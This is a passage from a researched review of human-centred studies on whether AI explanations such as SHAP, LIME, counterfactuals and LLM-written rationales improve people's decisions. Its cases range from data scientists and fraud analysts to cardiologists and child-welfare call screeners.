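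The charitable reading is more plausible for the nurses' explanations than for the patients'. Seeing what a nurse needs takes some knowledge of clinics, but most people have been patients and can guess that someone with a bad result will want to know what to do next. In their reflections, the students complained about having to use simple language but hardly mentioned the difficulty of working out what a nurse or patient would want to know, which also supports the researchers' view. A few students wrote suitable explanations with the same training and time, so the task was possible.

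The experiments support the first half of the theory's prediction, since the students filled their explanations with what developers want to know. Neither experiment tested the second half, which would require comparing the students with people from another profession, such as nurses, writing explanations of the same app. If the nurses did just as badly, the difficulty of the task would explain the problem, and the writers' profession would explain little.

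### Whether experts read the tools correctly

Explanations that require technical expertise might still help readers who have it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and can be read directly from its charts.

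The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. For instance, in 10% of the records of high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as software sometimes does when a value is missing. The charts then showed a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but a question had asked them about that.

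A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning used the same data and tools. Nearly half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to release it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use.

Participants also had to say what the scores on the charts represented. For explanations of a single prediction, 5.6% described the scores accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half misunderstood them, often taking them for the model's predictions. The researchers set a demanding standard, and someone can use a chart sensibly without being able to define its axis. Participants who read the charts more accurately were less inclined to release the model, as were those with more experience.

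### One input recorded twice

Another planted problem was that two columns recorded the same information about education. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show mathematically why such a duplicate matters. The earlier bank example is a simple case.

There, income added 0.15 to the predicted risk if it came first and 0.20 if it came after debt, averaging 0.175. Debt added 0.20 or 0.25, averaging 0.225. Suppose the bank records debt in two columns, once in pounds and once in dollars, and the model's predictions stay the same. The model then has three inputs, which can be revealed in six orders.

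- Income comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.15. In the other four it follows at least one debt column and adds 0.20. Its average is 0.183.
- The pounds column comes first in two orders and adds 0.20. In one order it follows income but precedes the dollars column, and adds 0.25. In the remaining three it adds nothing, because the dollars column has already revealed the debt. Its average is 0.108, and the dollars column gets the same.

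Income now tops the list, although neither the applicant nor the predictions have changed. An expert could avoid the mistake by adding the two debt columns together, but would first have to notice that they hold the same information. Real data are often harder, because columns such as income and house value overlap without being identical. Kumar and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether to count such columns as one input or two, and that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different figures.

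### Experts with and without the tools

Neither the 2020 study nor Weber's test with house prices had a control group that worked without an explanation tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, in an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data. Some used charts from SHAP or a GAM, others used interactive tools from Google or Microsoft, and the control group used an ordinary programming notebook.

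| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 19.7 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 |

Kaur and colleagues attribute the gap to "satisficing", settling for an answer that seems good enough. People who used static charts chose the answer that seemed obvious and moved on. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder. Participants reported more effort with these tools than with the static charts, but they were no more accurate.

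The result is less damaging to explanation tools than it looks, because the control group also had access to some explanations. Their notebook included code for ranking the inputs, and optional hints pointed them to further help. They didn't have a finished set of charts, so the experiment compares explanations that people must work to get with explanations that appear immediately.

The questions may also have favoured the control group. Each had a wrong answer designed to look obvious to someone who glanced at the charts, so people without the charts had less reason to choose it. This is a fair way to test whether charts lead people to answer carelessly, but a poor way to estimate how often that would happen at work, where questions aren't all designed to mislead.

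### Conclusions about the model and about the world

Researchers who publish studies based on these tools have more time than survey respondents, and reviewers check their work. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% of them drew problematic conclusions.

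In most of these papers' fields, it is easy to see why researchers are tempted to treat a fact about a model as a fact about the world. A bank's SHAP chart might show that debt raises the model's predicted risk of default, but the chart can't establish that debt makes borrowers default. Wang and colleagues cite Park and Kim, who took SHAP values as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer.

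The misreading is not inevitable, since its rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals. Together with the overall figure, this implies about 54% among the other 125. Stricter reviewing or better statistical training among authors could explain the difference.

A problematic conclusion may still be true, because a model that predicts well has often picked up real patterns. To see how often explanations match reality, Wang and colleagues created 81 artificial datasets in which they knew the true effect of every input. They trained accurate models on each and compared the explanations with the truth. On average, the explanations matched well on both the direction of an input's effect and its rank in importance, but in the worst cases the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5. Many of the criticised papers may therefore have reached correct conclusions,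 but their readers can't tell which ones did.

The failures occurred partly because similarly accurate models can rely on different inputs. Wang and colleagues trained ten models on one dataset with 20 inputs, and their accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. Yet an input that ranked first in one model ranked eleventh in another. Inputs that overlap, as the bank's two debt columns do, made such disagreements worse.

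Analysts can also check their results by training several models of similar accuracy and comparing the SHAP rankings. Across the artificial datasets, the more closely those rankings agreed, the closer they tended to be to the truth (correlation 0.79). Agreement between the models' predictions was almost unrelated to the rankings' accuracy (correlation 0.09). Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other methods.

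## Controlled experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

People can make good or bad decisions whether or not they read a chart correctly. To find out whether explanations help on balance, researchers therefore have to count right and wrong decisions made with and without explanations.

### Three groups and one informative comparison

An experiment can compare people who see an AI's explanations with people who have no AI, or with people who see only the AI's predictions. A full experiment therefore has three groups. One works without AI, one sees the AI's prediction for each case, and one sees the same predictions with explanations.

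*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Unaided students got 24.6% right, while students who saw the AI's answer and a language model's written explanation got 57.0% (calculated from the paper's separate results for right and wrong predictions).

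Accuracy more than doubled among people who saw the AI's answer with the explanations, but most of that gain came from seeing the answer, which was usually right. Another group saw only the AI's answer, and two more saw it with a heat map or with the probability of each option. All four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them were not significant.

An experiment can isolate what explanations add only by comparing people who see the AI's predictions alone with people who see both predictions and explanations. Including a group that works without the AI helps test whether the AI is worth having at all.

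In a smaller study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students each answered a puzzle alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation.

| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but their confidence didn't rise until they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. They had already committed to an answer twice by then and may have been reluctant to change their minds again, so this design could understate an explanation's effect on someone who sees everything at once. The experiment with separate groups avoids that problem and also found no gain.

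### The average effect over 33 studies

Twenty people per group is too few to detect a small benefit. A meta-analysis can help by pooling many experiments and giving more weight to the more precise ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 papers. All of the studies randomly assigned people to separate groups and compared their performance on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a mushroom is edible, whether a hotel review is fake or whether a borrower will repay.

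Since the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_E - \bar{x}_C}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_E$ is the average score of people with explanations, $\bar{x}_C$ is the average in the comparison group, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. (Haag used a version with a small correction for studies with few participants.)

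| People with predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Chance that a random person with explanations scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | about 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| People with predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |

The last column converts Haag's figures into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person without them. If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the difference between two such people, measured in units of that standard deviation, has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If explanations made no difference, it would be 50%.

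Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The advantage of people given explanations is then 5.2 points over unaided people (0.52 standard deviations) and 0.9 points over people given predictions alone (0.09 standard deviations). The smaller advantage amounts to nine more correct decisions in every thousand. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that would mean 900 fewer mistakes, which might be worthwhile if the explanations cost almost nothing. The difference between 0.52 and 0.09 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of predictions, because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

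Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which covers, for instance, whether the researchers properly randomized participants and whether they dropped any afterwards. In the comparison with predictions alone, the average effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

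In the comparison with unaided people, however, the low-risk studies reported a larger effect than the others (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference could be due to chance. This makes it more plausible that weak studies account for some of the apparent benefit of explanations but not for the benefit of AI predictions.

The low-risk figure of 0.05 is not significant, but that doesn't prove that explanations are useless. Its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the true average effect could be slightly harmful, zero or somewhat larger than 0.09. The interval excludes an average gain large enough to justify adding explanations to every screen to improve accuracy.

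### More reliance without better decisions

Explanations can change people's decisions considerably without making them more or less accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the model's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

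The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions. However, people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

Following a fairly accurate AI more often ought to help, unless people also follow its mistakes more often. In a task with two options, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gets the right answer, so

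$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r_c + (1-a)(1-r_w)$$

where $a$ is the share of predictions that are correct, $r_c$ is how often people accept correct predictions and $r_w$ is how often they accept wrong ones. Take an invented case in which the AI is right 70% of the time. With predictions alone, people accept 85% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 74.5%. Explanations then raise these rates to 88% and 57%. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.43, which is 74.5% again. Overreliance has cancelled the whole benefit.

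Marusich and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind when they separated right from wrong predictions. With explanations, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as their acceptance of correct ones, and in some conditions more. They had not planned this analysis, so the result is worth following up but not yet firm. It suggests average accuracy is too coarse a measure. A hospital where missed errors are deadly would want to know $r_w$ even if average accuracy stayed the same.

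When explanations used the most insistent language, people's reliance on the AI levelled off and they took much longer to answer, perhaps because the exaggeration made them suspicious.

### Cognitive fit theory and its prediction

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some tasks and hurt in others. Cognitive fit theory supports the second possibility.

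Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed the theory of cognitive fit in 1991 to explain conflicting results from studies of graphs and tables. A manager who needs the exact sales figure for March will do better with a table, and one who wants to know whether sales are rising will do better with a graph. According to the theory, people form a mental picture of a problem from both the task and the display. If the two call for the same kind of thinking, they can solve the problem directly. If not, they must first translate the information into a form they can use, which takes effort and leads to errors.

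The theory also applies to explanations, because they are displays. A counterfactual such as "the model would have approved this applicant with £5,000 more income" directly answers an applicant who asks what to change. But a loan officer who wants to know whether the score is wrong would have to turn the same statement into evidence about the model's reliability, and there may be no good way to do that. The theory therefore predicts that the same explanation will help with one task and not another, and that no kind of explanation will be best for every task.

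Haag compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

This comparison can't test the theory, though the result might look like evidence against it. Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate why, each with two kinds of explanation and two tasks. The numbers are effects in standard deviations.

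| | Fit matters: task A | Fit matters: task B | Fit is irrelevant: task A | Fit is irrelevant: task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Similar examples | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both worlds, each kind of explanation has an average effect of 0.10, so an analyst who groups the studies by explanation and ignores the task will find no difference between the kinds. Haag's result therefore counts against the advice to use one kind of explanation everywhere, but it doesn't show whether matching the explanation to the task matters.

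Haag's figures hint that fit between explanations and their users accounts for little of the difference in results between studies. If fit mattered a great deal, effects should vary widely. In his 68 comparisons of explanations with predictions alone, about half of the variation in results went beyond what chance would produce. But when he removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, so most of the experiments are consistent with much the same small effect.

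The theory could still be right. The five unusual results may be the cases where the fit was exceptionally good or bad. Also, nearly all the tasks involved sorting cases into categories, so the mental work may not have varied enough to reveal an effect of fit. Settling this would require rating how well each explanation suited its task before looking at the results.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 user studies and found contradictions on basic points. Some studies reported that counterfactuals increased trust and made people consider a recommendation for longer, while others found that they only added mental effort. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute these conflicts largely to researchers who described their tasks poorly, tested tools without a realistic context, or didn't test them on their intended users.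 When a paper barely describes the task, readers can't judge whether the explanation suited it.

### Experiments that vary the task

*Task-Driven Explanation Strategies* (Wang, Dai and Jin, 2026) reports two experiments, with 293 and 323 people, that directly tested whether the best kind of explanation depends on the task. Participants were given either similar examples or feature-based explanations, for either a decision or a creative task. Examples improved performance on decisions, and feature-based explanations improved performance on creative work. Cognitive fit theory predicts this kind of reversal, which wouldn't occur if one kind of explanation were better for every task.

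The researchers repeated the experiments with 51 and 47 people while recording electrical activity in the brain. The recordings agreed with the behavioural results. The researchers inferred from changes in brain rhythms that examples reduced mental effort during decisions and that feature-based explanations encouraged freer thinking during creative tasks. These inferences are less certain than the performance results because the same rhythm can accompany more than one mental process.

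It would also have been easy to predict the opposite, since examples might inspire creative work and a list of features might suit a careful decision. Unless the theory can identify a good match before anyone sees the scores, it will fit any reversal. In Haag's pooled results, examples also did no better than feature attributions for decisions, although the estimate for examples was imprecise.

Cohen and colleagues also compared tasks. After the visual puzzles, they gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six of the ten.

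| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted it when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with seeing only the AI's answer. Students who read the explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers and caught more of its mistakes. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. On the visual puzzles, however, students who read a language model's explanation solved only 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong.

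Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, where the reader has to translate sentences back into shapes (the cognitive fit account). But the human experts' written explanations of the same verbal questions helped much less, so the verbal format can't be the whole reason.

Other differences could explain the contrast. The researchers used a newer language model for the law questions than for the puzzles, and it may have written better explanations. The AI's mistakes came from only four questions, and mistakes on a different four might have been harder to catch. With 20 students per group, the size of the gain is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues say their experiments can't isolate the cause. The result still shows that a large benefit is possible and that Haag's average is not an upper limit.

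A competing account holds that whether an explanation helps depends on its information, not its form, and that it improves a decision if it tells the person something relevant they don't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes this approach in reanalysing two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions when people were trying to spot deceptive texts. The explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, because they contained hardly anything useful that people had not already picked up.

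Very few readers can spot a fake hotel review, though most can tell whether a reviewer liked a book. In one set of experiments covered by *Beyond AI advice* (2026), unaided people judged 51.1% of hotel reviews correctly, barely better than chance. For expert dermatologists in the same reanalysis, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy.

If the form account is right, a designer should redraw the chart, but if the information account is right, redrawing won't help, and the designer should first watch people do the task without explanations to learn what they are missing. The law questions fit the information account fairly well, since a written argument gives the reader steps to check, and a false step can reveal that the answer is wrong.

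### Explanations that carry no information

Research on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, suggests that satisfaction is often a poor substitute for accuracy, although it is much easier to measure. The idea of placebic explanations comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts their finding that people accepted an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience and thought about its content only if something prompted them to.

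Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations with chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin, while a computer recommended moves. One group got only the recommended moves. Another also got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. The last group got what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

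The score rewarded people for using few moves and little time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

A person who needs three moves scores 0.129 if they take 20 seconds and 0.102 if they take 32. The actionable group did significantly better in the test than the placebic group, whose scores dropped by about a fifth once the recommendations stopped.

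In the survey afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or with the computer, or in how well they thought the computer had explained its moves. A company that relied on the survey would therefore have no reason to prefer the explanations that taught people something.

Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but they found no such effect. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 survey responses per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. The actionable group didn't score significantly higher on the test than the group with no explanations. The study does show that satisfaction can stay the same while performance changes.

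Satisfaction can also match how much explanations help. On Cohen and colleagues' law questions, students rated the language model's explanations highest for understanding and clarity, and those explanations helped most. On the visual puzzles, students rated the language model's explanations 4.10 out of 5 for understanding, but the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. A designer therefore can't tell from ratings alone whether explanations help.

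### Conclusions an explanation does not support

People may feel satisfied because they believe an explanation has answered a question that it doesn't address. In Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, nine people without training in machine learning examined a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31:

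- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual
- a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if that input increased, and what the applicant could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four. Participants read the explanations correctly when the answer was there, but they seldom noticed when it was missing and instead worked one out from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

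| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The sign and size of a contribution show what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs in the smallest change were the most important ones | 7 of 9 |
| Curves | The input with the steepest or most striking curve mattered most to this score | 9 of 9 |

One participant reasoned that inputs with negative contributions were too low and needed to go up. This mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a model gives its best scores to people with three credit cards and lower scores to people with more or fewer. An applicant with five cards sees a negative contribution from "number of cards". If the applicant made the same mistake and took out a sixth card, the score would fall.

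Showing participants more explanations did not reliably help. When they saw all three side by side, they tended to use the one they found most intuitive for everything. If another explanation seemed consistent with it, they took this as proof that they had been reading the first one properly. This counts against the common suggestion that a dashboard should offer several explanations and let each user choose.

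The interviews may exaggerate the tendency, because people who are asked a question usually assume that it has an answer. In a later online test with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues gave everyone the option "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw only a feature attribution and a brief note about it, another saw only the curves, and the rest had help from a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits. In the first group, 67.6% of answers were right when the explanation contained the information, but only about 37% were right when it didn't (calculated from the overall score). So the tendency persists even when people can easily say that the explanation doesn't give the answer.

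These mistakes are another reason explanations might do so little for accuracy. A person can understand everything in an explanation and still use it for the wrong purpose, with no sign that anything is wrong, as there would be with unfamiliar jargon.

### Purposes that accuracy does not measure

Haag's meta-analysis covers decisions that people make with the explanation on the screen and that a researcher can mark right or wrong. Such decisions are a reasonable model of a nurse responding to an alert or an officer sorting loan applications, but the meta-analysis leaves out several other uses of explanations.

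Explanations may also help people learn, which Haag's analysis could miss. It excluded 19 papers because people did not have the explanation during the task, for instance because it came afterwards to help them with the next one. In the chess study, actionable explanations gave no advantage over placebic ones during practice, when the computer was recommending moves, but they did help more when people had to play alone. Similarly, an explanation might not help a trainee radiologist with today's diagnosis but might improve their diagnoses a year later.

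Haag also left out 15 papers in which people had to predict what a model would do, because that is a different task from making a good decision. But predicting what a model will do is close to the actual job of an auditor or developer, and an explanation could help with that without improving any of a loan officer's decisions.

Contesting a decision is even less like the tasks in these experiments, because a refused applicant doesn't classify anything. To test an explanation for this purpose, a researcher could take cases that a lender had wrongly refused and count how many applicants found the error, appealed and won. An explanation might help applicants do this without improving loan officers' accuracy, or the reverse.

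The experiments also hold the organisation constant. Participants can follow or reject the AI as they like, with no manager discouraging overrides and no queue of people waiting. Sociotechnical theory predicts that a tool's value depends on such conditions, so the small average effect doesn't show what would happen if an employer changed the tool and the work together. Professionals may also respond differently from online volunteers, so experiments with fraud analysts working on real transactions are a useful complement.

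## Studies of professionals using explanations in their work

Fraud analysts, doctors and social workers know more about their cases than laboratory volunteers do, but they also have to follow rules, work with colleagues and manage with limited time. Researchers have studied such professionals in controlled case reviews and by watching them at work.

### Fraud review with eight versions of one explanation

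Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether Shapley values help people review risky cases. They compared eight ways of filling in unknown inputs, a choice that affects the values. Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The screen showed a model's risk score, its rank among other scores and the data on the case. In most reviews it also showed a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied the version of the explanation, kept the layout the same, and included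 reviews with no explanation as a control.

They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. An odds ratio of 1 means the explanation made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the odds of a correct decision were higher with it. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

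| Version | How it fills in unknown inputs | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Sets them to zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
| Mean baseline | Sets them to the average | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Uniform | Picks any value in the range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Marginal | Copies them together from past cases | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
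| Joint-marginal | Draws each one separately from past cases | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Conditional | Copies them from cases with similar known inputs | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Counterfactual | Uses changes that would alter the prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Filtered conditional | Copies them from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

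Every interval for accuracy includes 1, so no version reliably made decisions better or worse. But the intervals are wide enough that a gain as small as the average in the pooled laboratory experiments could easily go undetected. For example, if people were right 80% of the time without explanations (an invented figure), the joint-marginal estimate would correspond to 83% with one, with an interval from 76% to 87%.

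All eight estimates for confidence are above 1, but only four of the intervals exclude 1, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is a little strong. The largest effect, from the conditional version, is substantial. If 40% of decisions were "strong" without an explanation, this version would raise that to about 51%, with an interval from 45% to 57%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues reasonably see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but someone can feel surer without deferring more. The paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong predictions with and without explanations, which would be the direct test.

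Explanations also did not reliably save time. The zero-baseline and uniform versions, which people tended to find confusing, lengthened the median review time by 16% and 11%, respectively.

Calling this a study of professionals also needs some qualification. Four of the five datasets concern maternal health, credit or income, and only one contains real card payments. The published results combine the five fraud analysts with everyone else, so an explanation could have helped the analysts without this showing in the results. Feedzai's involvement is less of a concern for the main result, because a company that works with explanations has little to gain from reporting that they don't improve accuracy. The researchers have also published the measurements from all 3,735 reviews.

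### Why technical scores did not predict usefulness

Developers usually compare explanation methods without involving the people who read the explanations. In a deletion test, software removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. An insertion test puts them back in the same order and records how quickly confidence rises. Other scores measure how much an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, or how much it changes when the inputs change slightly.

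Three of the eight versions show how poorly these scores matched people's opinions. The last column compares each version with the average explanation.

| | Concentration (average rank, 1 is best) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds ratio for a "clear" rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered conditional | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |
| Zero baseline | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
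| Joint-marginal | 5.0 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |

The filtered conditional version had the best scores for concentration and insertion, and the zero baseline had the best for deletion. People found both confusing and rated the joint-marginal version clearest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then compared individual cases, controlling for difficulty and experience, and found that none of the standard scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer inputs, contrary to the common belief that shorter explanations are easier to use.

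The main reason is that the tests check whether an explanation matches the model, but a reviewer has to judge whether the model is right. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction passes the deletion test as easily as a faithful explanation of a right one. In the experiment, people did much worse on cases where the model was badly wrong, and knowing which inputs had produced the score did not prevent this. They may have followed the model, or those cases may be hard for people and models alike.

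The display further weakened the connection because participants saw only the four largest contributions, while the technical scores depended on all the inputs, up to 54 in the fraud data. Two explanations could therefore differ a lot in concentration but look nearly the same to participants.

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute in a live payment system, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate them. For six versions, the network's top input matched the top input from a slower calculation 80% to 90% of the time on average, but the match was only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. These two versions raised confidence most, so their effect may come partly from errors in the estimates, although the researchers attribute the differences between versions to how the versions are defined.

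### Specialists reading cardiac alarms

A Danish study of heart monitoring had far fewer participants, but all were specialists judging cases from their own field. Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, worked with seven electrophysiologists, doctors who treat heart rhythm disorders. Their patients had implanted defibrillators, which send data to the hospital and can shock the heart to stop a dangerous rhythm.

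The study was "near-live", meaning that the doctors worked through five real past cases much as they would in the clinic. For each case, they read the file, chose what to do, and then received a printout from a model that predicted whether a dangerous rhythm would occur within 30 days. The printout showed an alarm or no alarm, a probability, and up to five factors for and five against the prediction, calculated with LIME.

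In 34 of the 35 walkthroughs, the doctors kept their original decision. Yet in 23 (66%) they agreed that the tool had supported their decision-making, and in 21 (60%) they agreed that the list of factors had done so. One doctor said it was nice to see the algorithm reacting to "the same parameters that I've discovered myself".

As in the fraud study, people felt better supported but did not act differently. However, the cases left little room for change. The doctors already intended to contact the patient in all 35 walkthroughs, so a high-risk prediction could not change that decision. Two of the five cases also involved a different rhythm disorder from the one the model predicted. A fair test of whether the tool can change decisions would need less clear-cut cases.

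It would also need to include wrong predictions, since all five in the study were correct. About a third of the model's alarms in testing had been false, and a doctor reassured by an explanation of a false alarm may be worse off.

The factor list did help doctors notice a problem with the data in the first case. Someone had recently reprogrammed the patient's device to record everything, which made the recorded episodes misleading. A probability alone would not have shown doctors that the model relied on those episodes. But a prediction can be correct even when its explanation reveals a weak basis. The alarm in this case was right, so a doctor who dismissed it because of the misleading episodes would have made a mistake.

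The doctors also suggested uses beyond informing their own decisions. One thought the output could help persuade colleagues to operate. Another suggested that technicians could use the factors to decide which patients to call in, without a doctor reading the whole transmission. Such uses could save time even if specialists' decisions stayed the same. However, the doctors were asked only whether they expected to decide faster, and were not timed with and without the tool.

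### A bare score in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk model to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, draws on hundreds of items in public records. About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The tool may have changed since then.

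The staff saw a number from 1 to 20, or a message about mandatory screening, with no explanation. The number reflected how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. If it was 18 or more, a supervisor who wanted to close the report without an investigation had to go through an override process.

Staff had received basic training in running the tool, but few remembered learning which inputs it used. The tool's designers and administrators deliberately told staff little about the model because they feared that staff who understood it would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. But the county also published detailed documentation on the web.

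#### What staff used instead

Call screeners relied mainly on the allegation and on what they had learned by phone. They considered who was reporting the family and why. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which could raise the score without any new danger to the child. In one case, staff overrode a high score because they attributed it to the record of a father who they knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, and the model had no record of the visit.

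Screeners also made their own explanations. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and ran the tool with and without a family member included to see what changed. This last method is an informal counterfactual test, and it gave them some real knowledge of the model.

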